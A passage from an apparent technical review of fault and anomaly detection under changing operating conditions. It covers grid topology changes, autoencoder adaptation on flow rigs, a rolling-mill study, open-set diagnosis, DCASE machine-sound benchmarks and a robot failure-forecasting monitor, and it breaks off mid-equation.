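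The researchers trained both networks on 36,000 simulated operating conditions for one layout. They then switched to a layout with five switches in different positions, then to one that differed from the original by two switches, and finally back to the original. After each change, they *fine-tuned* the networks by continuing training from the existing weights, using 3,600 simulated examples of the new layout.

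| Situation | Magnitude error | Angle error |
|---|---|---|
| Original layout | 0.015% | 0.010° |
| After a change, no adaptation | 0.072–0.090% | up to 0.098° |
| After fine-tuning | 0.025–0.027% | 0.018–0.020° |

Fine-tuning took about 30 seconds for magnitudes and 45 seconds for angles, compared with 25 and 16 minutes for full training. It recovered most of the lost accuracy. Even after the grid returned to its original layout, the magnitude error was 0.025% instead of the original 0.015%, because the method doesn't keep old weights. Storing them would have avoided this. With only 84 layouts, a utility could also fine-tune a model for each one in under two hours and switch between them immediately.

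The voltage error of 0.09% is six times the original error but still small compared with the few percent by which utilities usually allow voltages to vary. Power flows can be much more sensitive than voltages, as in the three-node grid, so a study of voltage errors can't show how well the same method would protect lines from overload.

### Noticing a change that nobody recorded

Conventional state estimators can find errors in the connection map from residuals. The software uses the recorded map to calculate what each meter should read for a given set of voltages. It then finds the voltages that minimise

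$$J(x)=\sum_i\left(\frac{z_i-h_i(x)}{\sigma_i}\right)^2,$$

where x is the set of voltages, z_i is a meter's reading, h_i(x) is the calculated reading and σ_i is the meter's typical error. If the map and meters are correct, the smallest J is on average about equal to the number of readings minus the number of unknowns. A much larger value means that no set of voltages on the recorded map fits the readings.

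The cause could be a bad meter, so the software removes the reading whose residual is largest relative to its expected size, then recalculates. If J stays high, or several large residuals surround the same line or substation, the map is a likely cause. The software or an engineer can then try other switch positions in the map to see which ones fit the readings.

In the three-node grid, suppose meters measure the injections and the flow on the direct line, each with a typical error of 3 MW. Line 1-2 is open, but the record shows it in service. The injections read 90, 0 and −90 MW, and the direct line reads 90 MW. The best fit to the recorded network puts 65.5 MW on the direct line, leaving residuals of 24.5 MW there and about 8 MW at nodes 1 and 3. Dividing each residual by 3 MW, squaring the results and adding them gives a J of about 82. If the recorded network were correct, J would average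 2, because there are four readings and two unknown angles, and would exceed 6 only 5% of the time. Removing line 1-2 from the recorded network makes every reading fit, and J falls to 0.

That doesn't prove line 1-2 is open. Node 2 neither supplies nor draws power, so opening line 2-3 would produce the same four readings. A faulty meter on the direct line would also explain them. More measurements can separate these explanations:

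| Explanation | Flow on line 1-2 | Voltage angle at node 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Meter on the direct line reads 30 MW too high | 30 MW | halfway between nodes 1 and 3 |
| Line 1-2 open | 0 | same as node 3 |
| Line 2-3 open | 0 | same as node 1 |

A meter on line 1-2 would distinguish a faulty meter from an outage but wouldn't show which line was open. A synchronised sensor at node 2 would distinguish all three cases.

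Residuals are informative only if there are more readings than unknowns. Without the meter on the direct line, the three injections fit the recorded map perfectly and J is 0, even though the line is overloaded. Many distribution grids have too few sensors for this method. On the 240-node grid, Elsherif and colleagues calculate that a conventional estimator would need sensors at 113 sites, while their neural networks use eight.

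They instead trained a separate neural network to identify which layout is in use from the currents at those eight sites. It picked the correct layout out of 84 more than 99.9% of the time, with several kinds of simulated measurement noise. Accuracy fell to between 88% and 91% when the researchers chose the sensor sites only to estimate voltages well.

At 99.9% accuracy, a network that identified the grid layout once a minute would be wrong about 1.4 times a day. The published procedure starts fine-tuning whenever the identified layout changes, so a single error could retrain a good model for the wrong layout. Waiting for several matching results would reduce this risk but delay detection.

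A bigger limitation is that the network can only output one of the 84 layouts on its list. If a storm brings down a line that has no switch, or a crew connects a temporary cable, the true layout may not be among them. The network would then output a wrong layout, much as a fault classifier can mislabel a fault it wasn't trained on. Moshtagh and colleagues make the same criticism of an earlier method from the same research group, because it could detect changed switch positions but not line openings.

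Results from Deng and colleagues hint at a method that needs no list. In two example cases, their model gave more weight to nodes near an opened line, which they interpret as automatic perception of the change. But they didn't test whether these weights could trigger a reliable alarm. Classifying voltage stability correctly after an unrecorded outage is useful, but it doesn't correct the control room's map of the network, which other software may depend on.

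Using residuals to detect an unrecorded line opening is well established in conventional estimators. None of these grid studies tested it, so they provide no detection rate, false-alarm rate or delay for using it alongside a neural network.

Some safeguards could hide evidence of drift. Moshtagh and colleagues check each sensor reading before it reaches their model, and if it is too far from its average in the training data, their software replaces it with that average. This kept errors low when they corrupted 10% to 50% of the inputs. After an outage, however, a correct reading can also be far from its training average, and the software would replace it with a value typical of the old network layout. They leave the combination of bad data and topology changes to future work.

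### What simulated networks leave out

In most of these experiments, the same simulator produced the training data and the correct answers. Elsherif and colleagues fine-tuned their model on new examples from a simulation with exactly the right line properties. A real utility's line data contain errors, and a model fine-tuned on a slightly wrong simulation will learn those errors. The error of 0.026% therefore measures agreement with the simulator, and the error on the actual grid could be larger.

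Simulated records are also unusually complete. Vaquet and colleagues note that documentation of real pipe layouts is often missing or wrong. Each L-Town simulation contained only one leak, but a real network has old leaks, unfinished repairs and new customers, any of which can change the pressures in the same week as a new leak.

Moshtagh and colleagues tested their model with failed sensors, alone and together with line outages, and it still gave reasonable estimates. But real failures are often related, which independent random noise doesn't reproduce. A storm can open a line, cut power to nearby sensors and delay their messages at the same time, so readings may disappear where they matter most for the estimate.

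The most serious events are often also missing. Caetano and colleagues discarded training layouts in which the grid split into separate parts or the power-flow calculation failed to reach a solution, and Moshtagh and colleagues chose outages that kept the grid in one piece. These choices make it possible to calculate an error, but they exclude some of the conditions closest to a blackout.

Simulations can also make rare events much more common than they are on a working grid. Half the test cases in the voltage-stability study were unstable, which is useful for training but unrealistic. On the new layouts of the 69-node grid, the model raised false alarms in 14 of 770 stable cases, or 1.8%. If one fault in a thousand led to instability, a thousand faults would produce about 18 false alarms and one correct one. An operator would need to know how often faults really cause instability to judge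 whether the alarms were worth acting on. Sadric and colleagues report that few of these methods have been deployed on real grids.

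## Experiments that separate new operating conditions from faults

A cold-rolling mill thins steel strip by squeezing it between pairs of rolls. The torques and motor currents change when the mill switches to a new product, but also when a bearing begins to fail. A detector can therefore mistake a new product for a failure, as Wojak-Strzelecka, Bobek and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Differentiating Between Failures and Domain Shifts in Industrial Data Streams*. A model that adapts by itself can instead learn to treat a failure as a new product.

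Conditional tests solve part of this problem, but they need earlier data from the same operating mode. The experiments in this section cover modes for which a plant has little or no data. Several used data from test rigs.

### How an autoencoder can learn to accept a fault

Many of these experiments use an *autoencoder*, a neural network that compresses a set of sensor readings into a few numbers and then reconstructs the readings from them. Engineers train it only on data from healthy equipment, so it learns how the readings normally relate to each other. Readings that break this pattern have large residuals, which are the differences between the actual and reconstructed values.

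Suppose two pressure sensors on a pipe normally read in a ratio of 2 to 1, and the autoencoder reconstructs each pair of readings as the nearest pair with that ratio. A blockage makes the sensors read 2.0 and 1.5 bar. The nearest normal pair is 2.2 and 1.1 bar, so the residuals are −0.2 and 0.4 bar. On another day, operators start a second pump, which is harmless, and the sensors read 3.0 and 2.0 bar. The nearest normal pair is 3.2 and 1.6 bar, so the residuals are again −0.2 and 0.4 bar, and no threshold on them can separate the blockage from the second pump.

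*Test-time adaptation* means updating a deployed model with the unlabelled data it receives. If the autoencoder kept training while the second pump was running, it would learn the new ratio and the false alarm would stop. But if it kept training during the blockage, it would learn to reconstruct 2.0 and 1.5 bar just as well, and the blockage alarm would stop too.

One safeguard is to update the autoencoder only on readings it already scores as normal. Mao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When Normal-Only Updates Are Not Enough*, tested this on nine benchmarks from fields such as water treatment, server monitoring and spacecraft. The area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect detector, rose by more than 0.005, their threshold for a clear gain, in only 27 of 180 combinations of benchmark, training settings and random seed.

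The researchers then used the benchmark labels to keep every anomaly out of the updates and include all the normal readings, which would be impossible in a real plant. This raised the number of clear gains to 90. Poor selection of readings therefore probably explains 63 of the failures, but the 90 combinations that still showed no clear gain must have had some other problem.

With these label-based updates, the reconstruction error fell in all 180 combinations, but detection got worse in 75. This can happen because detection depends on how the errors on faulty readings rank against those on healthy ones. Suppose an update cuts the error on an unusual but healthy reading from 1.0 to 0.6, and the error on a faulty reading from 1.2 to 0.5. The autoencoder now reconstructs both readings better, but the healthy one looks more suspicious than the faulty one.

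The results also varied widely across benchmarks. Label-based updates raised the average score by 0.12 on SWaT, the water-treatment dataset, and by 0.33 on PUMP, another industrial dataset. They lowered it by 0.09 on data from a wearable device for people with Parkinson's disease.

*CANDI* (Kim, Mok and colleagues, 2026) chooses the readings more carefully. It looks for probable false alarms, meaning readings with a high error whose compressed form is close to that of healthy readings that also had high errors. It learns from these and from some readings with moderate errors. It updates only small networks attached to the autoencoder, not the autoencoder itself.

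On SWaT, this raised the AUC from 0.83 to 0.89. The AUC is the probability that a faulty reading gets a higher score than a healthy one, so guessing gives 0.5. However, an older method that updates the whole model on readings it scores as normal also reached 0.89. Mao and colleagues tried a version of CANDI in 45 combinations and found a clear gain in 7. Removing every window with a known anomaly from its selection raised the number of clear gains only to 8, while learning from every fully healthy window raised it to 25. This suggests the method's main weakness was leaving out useful healthy data, not learning from faults.

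### Letting only control variables correct the model

*Continuous Test-time Domain Adaptation for Efficient Fault Detection under Evolving Operating Conditions* (Sun and Fink, 2025) presents TARD, a method that limits which variables can influence the correction. TARD divides a plant's data into control variables w, such as air and water inflow rates, and sensor measurements x, such as pressures. Sun and Fink assume that a change in the control variables indicates a new operating condition and not a fault.

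They first train an autoencoder f on plentiful healthy data. It receives both x and w but reconstructs only x, so an unusual control variable doesn't produce a residual of its own. They then freeze the autoencoder and train a small second network, h, on a limited number of healthy samples from the new conditions. This network receives only the control variables and predicts how far the autoencoder's output will be wrong. The corrected prediction is

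$$\hat{x} = f(x, w) + h(w).$$

During operation, h keeps adjusting to the average and spread of the control variables in each new batch. The software divides each residual by the sensor's average reading, then combines the average and the largest of these scaled residuals into one score. It smooths the score over a short window so that a single extreme reading won't trigger an alarm. It raises an alarm when the smoothed score exceeds α times the average residual on the healthy samples, where α is set by hand.

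In the pressure example, w would record how many pumps are running. h would learn from healthy hours with two pumps to subtract 0.2 bar from the first prediction and add 0.4 bar to the second, which would remove the residuals. During the blockage only one pump is running, so h makes no correction and the residuals remain. But h is trained on sensor readings, so if the blockage were already present in the supposedly healthy samples, h would learn to correct for it.

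An earlier experiment from the same laboratory gives some support for separating control variables from measurements. In *DyEdgeGAT*, Zhao and Fink (2023) found that a simple network that predicted measurements from control variables had an AUC of 0.78 on synthetic data, compared with 0.74 for an autoencoder that treated all variables alike.

### Results from two flow rigs

Sun and Fink tested TARD on data from the Three-Phase Flow Facility at Cranfield University, which can pump air, water and oil through pipes and up a riser more than ten metres high. They trained the autoencoder on three recordings with varying flows. For each of six injected faults, they then used 2,500 healthy samples for adaptation, about 42 minutes of readings taken once per second.

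The other dataset, PRONTO, came from an experiment with air and water at the same university. Tan, Stief and colleagues created its faults by turning hand valves in small steps, as they describe in *Multiphase flow facility case study technical report*. One valve let air leak out, another restricted the air supply, and a third diverted part of the flow around a horizontal section of pipe. They created each fault at only two combinations of air and water flow. Sun and Fink used 3,000 healthy samples for the original training and 500 for adaptation.

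The experiments compared TARD with the unadapted autoencoder and two other methods. Adaptive batch normalisation (AdaBN) rescales values inside the network using the average and spread of each new batch. The MMD method trains the network to keep the MMD between its internal representations of old and new data small. The table gives the F1 scores for all four methods.

| Rig | Fault | No adaptation | AdaBN | MMD | TARD |
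|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cranfield | Air-line blockage | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.70 |
| Cranfield | Water-line blockage | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| Cranfield | Blocked inlet to top separator | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| Cranfield | Open bypass | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| Cranfield | Slugging | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Cranfield | Pressurised two-inch line | 0.94 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
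| PRONTO | Air leakage | 0.62 | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.76 |
| PRONTO | Air blockage | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| PRONTO | Diverted flow | 0.11 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.69 |

TARD had or tied for the highest score on every fault except PRONTO's air blockage. Ordinary test-time adaptation can make detection worse, as when AdaBN cut the F1 score for air leakage from 0.62 to 0.36. If a leak lowers a pressure throughout a batch, subtracting the batch average also removes much of the leak's effect. TARD avoids this by applying its batch adjustment only to control variables.

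F1 scores alone exaggerate some of TARD's gains. According to the fault times that Sun and Fink list, the air-line blockage was present for two thirds of the recordings. A monitor that raised an alarm at every reading would therefore have an F1 score of 0.80, higher than TARD's 0.70. If the recordings count as one batch, the published accuracy and F1 score imply that adaptation increased TARD's detection rate from about 28% to about 65% of faulty readings, but also increased its false alarms from about 7% to about 45% of healthy readings. The AUC stayed at 0.61, so TARD raised more alarms without separating faulty readings from healthy ones any better.

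The evidence is stronger for two of the other faults. The AUC rose from 0.73 to 0.83 for the blocked separator inlet, and from 0.50, no better than guessing, to 0.78 for the diverted flow. The diverted flow is a hard test because Tan and colleagues saw a change only at the bottom of the riser, not at the top. Extra pressure sensors that took 5,000 readings a second could detect it, but TARD used only the ordinary process data.

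TARD's advantage also varied between recordings of the same fault. Sun and Fink report three recordings of the blocked separator inlet. TARD raised the F1 score from 0.64 to 0.86 in the one with changing flows, and from 0.71 to 0.86 in one with steady flows. In the other steady recording, TARD reached only 0.34, compared with 0.32 for no adaptation, 0.35 for AdaBN and 0.41 for MMD.

Sun and Fink conclude that TARD keeps false alarms low, but they report neither a false-alarm rate nor a detection delay. Ruiz-Cárcel, Lao and colleagues at Cranfield reported both for an older statistical method in their 2016 paper, *Canonical Variate Analysis for Performance Degradation under Faulty Conditions*. The method finds the combinations of past readings that best correlate with future ones. They trained it on 20 combinations of air and water flow, then tested it on healthy data and on three faults.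 They counted an alarm as a detection only if it lasted for 60 consecutive readings.

The method tracks two statistics, T² for the part of the data that the model explains and Q for the rest. For a valve that had stopped responding, T² took 655 seconds to detect the fault and gave false alarms on 0.02% of readings, while Q took 515 seconds and gave false alarms on 36%. For a partly blocked air outlet, T² took 510 seconds with 0.26% false alarms, and Q took 459 seconds with 14%. In healthy runs, T² gave false alarms on 0.31% of readings at flow settings used in training and 0.35% at other settings. The faults differ from those in the TARD tests, so the figures aren't directly comparable. But the healthy runs show that broad training data can keep T² false alarms low at new settings without adaptation.

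### Is slugging a fault?

Slugging occurs when water collects at the bottom of the riser and blocks the air until enough pressure builds up to push the water out. Tan and colleagues call slugging an intermittent fault, and Sun and Fink count it among the six Cranfield faults. In their earlier study, however, Zhao and Fink trained models on PRONTO's stable flows and used slugging as a new operating condition that should not raise an alarm.

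They measured success with an "ambiguity" score,

$$\text{ambiguity} = 1 - 2\,|\mathrm{AUC} - 0.5|,$$

where the AUC describes how well a model's scores separate slugging from normal flow. The ambiguity is 1 when a model can't tell them apart and 0 when it separates them perfectly. A monitor that did well on this measure would fail to detect slugging in the Cranfield tests. Engineers therefore have to decide which changes are harmful before they can choose or assess a monitor.

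### When a control variable carries the fault

TARD assumes that a changed control variable is harmless, which is usually true of a set point that an operator types in. But in both of Sun and Fink's tests, the control variables included the measured flows of air and water. Ruiz-Cárcel and colleagues explain that at Cranfield, a controller uses the air-flow reading to adjust the inlet valve. A fault can therefore affect this reading, the valve's position, or both.

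Suppose the set point is 120 cubic metres of air an hour, and a blockage limits the flow to 100 even with the valve fully open. TARD would receive the measured flow of 100 as a control variable and could correct its predictions to the pressures that are normal at that flow, which would hide part of the fault. If TARD received the set point of 120 instead, the low pressures would still produce residuals.

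With a smaller blockage, the controller could keep the flow at 120 by opening the valve further, much as a controller masked a worn valve in the section on causal models. The valve's position would then be the clearest sign of the fault. TARD's Cranfield version includes the inlet valves' positions among the sensor measurements, but its PRONTO version doesn't, even though Tan and colleagues recorded both the set points and the valve openings. It would be safer to treat set points as control variables and measured flows and valve positions as sensor measurements, as Ruiz-Cárcel and colleagues do in their model.

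*Monitoring Model Drift in Feedback-Controlled Systems via Efficacy and Efficiency Metrics*, a 2026 conference paper by Baldo, Tamssaouet and colleagues, proposes monitoring the controller's effort directly. The researchers simulated a control loop and added a growing disturbance to its measured output. The controller compensated, so the gap between the desired and measured output barely changed, but the control signal grew steadily.

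Their method divides time into windows and computes two quantities for each window:

$$E = \int u(t)^2\,dt, \qquad J = \int |e(t)|\,dt,$$

where u is the control signal and e is the gap between desired and measured output. In normal operation, a straight line relating J to E explained 92% of the variation in J. The monitor tracks departures from this line. A brief departure suggests a passing disturbance, while a lasting one suggests drift. With a mild drift, a cumulative-sum chart raised an alarm at about 40 seconds, and it raised none in the run without drift.

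The simulation used one linear system and a target that changed 20 times a second, so that the loop never settled. A plant that holds the same set point for hours would give much less information about the line. The experiment shows how to reveal a hidden drift, but a new operating condition, such as thicker oil, could also require more effort for the same accuracy. Baldo and colleagues leave changing operating conditions to future work, so they don't show how to tell drift from a harmless change.

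### New steel products and a failing bearing

Wojak-Strzelecka and colleagues leave the final decision to a person and try to give that person better evidence. They used a simulator of a cold-rolling mill with four stands, each with its own pair of rolls, based on measurements from a Polish steel company. Their 10,000 samples cover four products and one bearing failure on stand 2:

| Samples | Production | Share labelled anomalous |
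|---|---|---|
| 1–8,000 | Product 1 | 8.5% |
| 8,001–8,500 | Product 2 | 10.8% |
| 8,501–9,000 | Product 2 with failing bearing | 77.4% |
| 9,001–9,500 | Product 3 | 6% |
| 9,501–10,000 | Product 4 | 12.6% |

The researchers first trained four standard anomaly detectors on Product 1: an isolation forest, local outlier factor, a one-class support vector machine and an autoencoder. All four tended to flag the new products as well as the failure, so an operator could not have used their alarms to distinguish a new product from the failure.

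The proposed method begins by finding the moments of change. It estimates the KL divergence between a reference set and the newest sample, using only the current and torque on each stand. It passes the result to a *Page-Hinkley test*, which adds up how far each value x_i exceeds the running average x̄_i by more than a tolerance δ:

$$m_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t}\left(x_i-\bar{x}_i-\delta\right), \qquad \text{alarm if } m_t-\min_{i\le t} m_i>\lambda.$$

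Suppose the divergence has averaged 1.0 over a long period, δ is 0.5 and the threshold λ is 14. The sum falls by about 0.5 per sample while nothing changes. If the divergence then rises to 3.0, the sum grows by about 1.5 per sample, and the test raises an alarm after ten samples.

After an alarm, the software starts a new reference set. In the rolling-mill data, it detected changes at samples 8,010, 8,550, 9,042 and 9,515, with delays of 10, 50, 42 and 15 samples. The longest delay was for the bearing failure. All four changes were abrupt, and the researchers acknowledge that gradual changes would be harder to locate.

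The software then adapts a classifier to the new conditions in batches of 50 samples. The classifier predicts whether each sample is anomalous. A method called SHAP calculates how much each input contributed to each prediction, using the Shapley rule described earlier for dividing a change among mechanisms.

For example, suppose a classifier's average anomaly probability is 0.1 and it gives one sample a probability of 0.8. Using only that sample's current would raise the probability from 0.1 to 0.5, and using only its torque would raise it to 0.3. If the current comes first, it contributes 0.4 and the torque contributes 0.3. If the torque comes first, it contributes 0.2 and the current contributes 0.5. Averaging over both orders gives SHAP values of 0.45 for the current and 0.25 for the torque, which add up to the total rise of 0.7.

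An expert from the mill had named current and torque as the most important signs of bearing wear. When the classifier adapted to the failure, the median SHAP values for current and torque on stand 2 fell clearly below their values for the new products, which pointed to the correct stand. The researchers also ran a Page-Hinkley test on the medians to see whether software could detect the shift. The test detected it on stand 2 but also flagged the torque on stands 3 and 4, which the researchers consider probable false alarms.

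The operator therefore decides after comparing the SHAP charts with the raw signals and information such as recent bearing replacements. By then the classifier has already adapted, so an operator who ignored the charts could keep using a model that had learned from the failure. The first SHAP values would also arrive at least 100 samples after the failure began, because detecting the change took 50 samples and the first batch contains another 50.

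The classifier also needs labels. A batch of 50 would contain about 5 anomalous samples during normal production of Product 2 and about 39 during the failure. Anyone who could correctly label a batch from the failure would already have strong evidence that something was wrong. SHAP could still help them find the failing stand, but much of the evidence that separates the failure from a new product comes from the labels.

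An expert from the steel factory reviewed the results and agreed with them. The study did not measure how often operators would decide correctly from the charts alone, or how long they would take.

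## Benchmarks that withhold faults, and robots whose parts wear

An expert at the rolling mill could name the signs of bearing wear in advance, but nobody can do that for an unseen fault. Researchers imitate unseen faults by withholding some known faults from training, or by training only on healthy machines. Robotics researchers have also tested whether a monitor still works when a part wears in a way its training didn't cover.

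### Why a classifier gives a new fault a familiar name

A typical fault classifier computes a score o_c for each state it knows, such as "healthy" or "misaligned", and converts the scores to probabilities with the *softmax* function:

$$p_c = \frac{\exp(o_c)}{\sum_{j}\exp(o_j)}.$$

These probabilities add up to 1 over the known states, so the classifier has to label a new fault as one of those states. A high probability means only that one known state fits much better than the others, and that state may still fit badly.

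Suppose a healthy pump vibrates at 2 mm/s on average and a misaligned one at 5 mm/s, both with a standard deviation of 1 mm/s, and both states are equally common. A classifier trained on these two states assigns a 98.9% probability of misalignment to a reading of 5 mm/s. A cracked impeller, a fault absent from its training data, then makes the pump vibrate at 10 mm/s. That reading is far from both states but even further from "healthy", so the classifier assigns misalignment a probability above 99.9999%, higher than it does for a typical misaligned pump.

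### From noticing a fault to naming it

A monitor needs only a model of healthy behaviour to detect that a pump is behaving abnormally. To determine that the behaviour matches no known fault, it also needs examples of the known faults. For the monitor to diagnose the new fault when it recurs, someone has to group the cases of that fault and name the group.

Models of healthy behaviour include the autoencoders and TARD from the previous section. Such a model would raise an alarm at both 10 mm/s and 5 mm/s, without indicating that only one of these readings is new.

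A classifier with a rejection rule can make that distinction. The simplest rule rejects a reading if the highest probability is too low. This works for a new fault at 3.5 mm/s, halfway between the two known states, where the classifier gives each state a probability of 50%, but it fails for the cracked impeller.

A distance rule measures how far a reading is from known examples of the state that the classifier chose. *Open-Set Fault Diagnosis in Multimode Processes via Fine-Grained Deep Feature Representation*, by Li, Atoui and Li (2025), uses the Mahalanobis distance d, which counts standard deviations and allows for correlations, and converts it to a rejection probability q:

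$$d=\sqrt{(r-\mu)^{\mathsf T}\Sigma^{-1}(r-\mu)},\qquad q = 1-\exp\left[-\left(\frac{d-\tau}{\lambda}\right)^{\kappa}\right].$$

Here r is the list of features that a neural network extracts from the readings, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of those features for the chosen state. The software fits τ, λ and κ to the largest distances among correctly classified training examples, so q measures how extreme a new distance is compared with them. If d is below τ, q is 0.

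In the pump example, the only feature is vibration. Suppose τ is 2, λ is 1, κ is 1.5, and the software rejects a reading when q exceeds 0.95.

| Reading | Classifier's answer | Distance d | q | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 mm/s, misaligned | misaligned, 98.9% | 0 | 0 | correct |
| 10 mm/s, cracked impeller | misaligned, over 99.9999% | 5 | 0.994 | rejected as unknown |
| 5.5 mm/s, loose mounting (also unseen) | misaligned, 99.8% | 0.5 | 0 | wrongly accepted |

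No threshold can correct the result in the last row without also rejecting ordinary cases of misalignment. The monitor needs another measurement that separates the two faults, such as the direction of the vibration.

Plants with several operating modes need more than one centre per state. Suppose the known cases of misalignment came from two pump speeds, with vibration centred on 5 mm/s at one speed and 15 mm/s at the other. A single centre would be at 10 mm/s, the same vibration as the cracked impeller, so the rule would accept the cracked impeller as misalignment. Li and colleagues therefore split each state's examples into as many clusters as the plant has modes and measure the distance to the nearest cluster.

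To name new faults, an engineer can cluster the rejected cases. K-means, for example, places a chosen number of centres among the cases, assigns each case to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its cases, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. An expert then inspects a few cases from each cluster, and the engineer retrains the classifier with any new fault as an extra state.

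But separate clusters can come from the same fault. In the features that Li and colleagues plot for a simulated chemical plant, one fault forms separate clusters in two operating modes, so an expert who relied on the clusters alone might report two new faults. Their method labels the cases it rejects "unknown" and doesn't try to group them.

### Withheld faults in a simulated chemical plant

The Tennessee Eastman process is a standard simulation of a chemical plant for testing fault diagnosis. The version that Li and colleagues used has six operating modes and 28 programmed faults. They trained their network on normal operation and 12 faults, and withheld three others:

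- fault 6, a loss of one of the raw materials
- fault 12, random variation in the temperature of the condenser's cooling water
- fault 20, whose cause the benchmark lists as unknown

Each of the 18 tests covered two operating modes and one withheld fault. Each simulation lasted 100 hours, with a reading every three minutes and the fault starting at hour 30.

On average, the method accepted 1.28% of samples from unseen faults as a known state. It also wrongly rejected 1.12% of samples from known states. Six standard rejection rules rejected similar shares of known samples, between 1.1% and 1.8%, but on average each accepted more than half of the samples from unseen faults.

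The results also depend on which fault the researchers withheld. The table averages the published accuracies over the six pairs of modes. Accuracy counts both correct diagnoses of known states and correct rejections.

| Rejection rule | Fault 6 | Fault 12 | Fault 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 93.8% | 83.0% | 71.8% |
| OpenMax, distance to each state's average | 92.9% | 69.2% | 57.4% |
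| Li and colleagues, one centre per mode | 98.0% | 98.3% | 97.8% |

The unseen fault made up roughly 43% of the samples in each test, judging by the simulation lengths and the data split. An accuracy of 57% therefore means that OpenMax classified almost every sample of fault 20 as a known class. The loss of a raw material was much easier to recognise as new, even for the older rules.

A working plant would have far fewer unseen faults. With a reading every three minutes, rejecting 1.12% of known states would produce about five false reports of an unknown fault a day, or about 160 a month. A new fault that lasted an hour would add only 20 readings, which anyone clustering the rejected cases would have to find among those 160. Requiring several rejections in a row would reduce the false reports but lengthen the detection delay, which the study doesn't report.

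The method requires the number of operating modes as an input, and every mode in the tests also appeared in training, so the tests don't show what happens when a plant enters a new mode. In that mode, the plant's readings could all be far from every known cluster, and the method might report an unknown fault even though the plant is healthy.

Li and colleagues also tested their method on a small physical system at Wuhan University of Technology that uses a condenser to control the temperature of a heating loop. They trained the network on normal operation and one of two blockages, then presented the other. Its accuracy was 99.7%, compared with 99.5% for an existing rule called ViM. The experiment had so few states to tell apart that it gives little reason to prefer the new method, but it does show that rejection can work with real sensors.

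### Listening to machines that nobody has heard fail

DCASE (Detection and Classification of Acoustic Scenes and Events) is a research competition with a task on detecting faulty machines by their sound. *Description and Discussion on DCASE 2023 Challenge Task 2* (2023) explains that methods from the first edition, in 2020, failed to distinguish faulty machines from healthy ones when conditions changed. The organisers have included such changes in the task since 2021.

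*Description and Discussion on DCASE 2026 Challenge Task 2* (Nishida, Harada and colleagues, 2026) sets out the latest rules. For each type of machine, teams receive 990 clips of healthy operation in familiar conditions and only 10 in shifted conditions, where the speed, load, microphone position or background noise may differ. The machines in the final test are of new types, and teams receive no faulty clips of them, so they can't tune their methods on those machines. A system must give every test clip an anomaly score and apply one threshold, without knowing which conditions the clip came from.

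The organisers' baseline is an autoencoder that reconstructs short stretches of sound. Its anomaly score is either the average squared reconstruction error or a Mahalanobis distance based on the errors. The table gives the baseline's AUC on the seven machine types that teams use for development. "Emulated" recordings combine earlier recordings with the measured acoustics of a laboratory.

| Machine | Squared error: familiar | Squared error: shifted | Mahalanobis: familiar | Mahalanobis: shifted |
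|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Gearbox (emulated) | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| Bearing (emulated) | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Slide rail (emulated) | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.66 | 0.49 |
| Valve (emulated) | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Toy car | 0.76 | 0.38 | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Toy car (emulated) | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Average | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.55 |

With the squared error, the average AUC falls by 0.15, which leaves the baseline barely better than guessing in shifted conditions. It is worse than guessing for the toy car, where an AUC of 0.38 means that a healthy car in shifted conditions gets a higher anomaly score than a faulty car 62% of the time.

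*The MERL Systems for DCASE 2026 Challenge Task 2* (Fujimura, Wichern and colleagues, 2026) describes the winning approach. A large audio network converts each clip into features, and the system measures how far they are from those of the nearest healthy training clips. A second microphone further from the machine picks up mostly background noise, and the researchers trained the network to ignore the noise by using this recording.

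They also adjust for the shortage of clips from shifted conditions. Suppose healthy clips are typically 1 unit from their nearest neighbour in familiar conditions, but 3 units in shifted conditions because there are only 10 clips to compare with. A healthy clip at distance 3 in shifted conditions would then look worse than a faulty one at distance 2 in familiar conditions. Dividing each distance by the typical distance nearby gives the healthy clip a score of 1 and the faulty one a score of 2. The researchers use a more elaborate version of this rescaling.

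The official score combines the AUC in both conditions with a measure of performance at low false-alarm rates, and guessing gives about 50. In DCASE's published results, the winner scored 70.2 on the new machine types and the squared-error baseline scored 59.8. Because the score mixes the two conditions, it doesn't show how much of the gap between them the winner closed. Another entry from the same team had the best score on the development machines, 66.2 compared with 64.6 for the eventual winner, but scored only 66.0 on the new ones. A team choosing one system to deploy by its development score would therefore have picked the one that did worse on the new machines.

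Setting the threshold is also difficult, because teams have no faulty clips to set it with. One entry scored 61.7, above the baseline, but its threshold was so low that it raised an alarm on every clip. The winner caught between 46% and 100% of faulty clips, depending on the machine. Half of the test clips were faulty, so its published precision implies that it also raised alarms on roughly 17% of clips from healthy toy drones and 65% of clips from healthy dust-collector blowers. Few factories could use an alarm with such high false alarm rates on single clips, although averaging over many clips might help.

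### A robot monitor that learns from outcomes

Neither benchmark lets the monitor learn after deployment. In *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues (2026) tested a monitor that does. The robots were controlled by *vision-language-action models*, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The monitor uses the model's internal activations to predict whether the current attempt at a task will fail. It doesn't identify the cause, so it needs no list of faults.

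The researchers simulated robot arms doing household tasks and changed the conditions without passing this information to the monitor. Some changes were visible, such as dimmer light or a moved camera. To imitate wear, they cut the friction of the robot's fingers to 10% or 3% of normal in two sets of tasks, and in others reduced every movement to 70% of the commanded size. Worn fingers look the same on camera, but failures rose from 26% to 37% of attempts in one set of tasks with worn fingers, and from 12% to 38% in the other. This is concept drift, because similar images now lead to failure more often.

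One version of the monitor stayed frozen after training on attempts in normal conditions. The learning version kept the same neural network but refitted its last layer after every attempt. Apart from a small term for numerical stability, the new weights θ minimise

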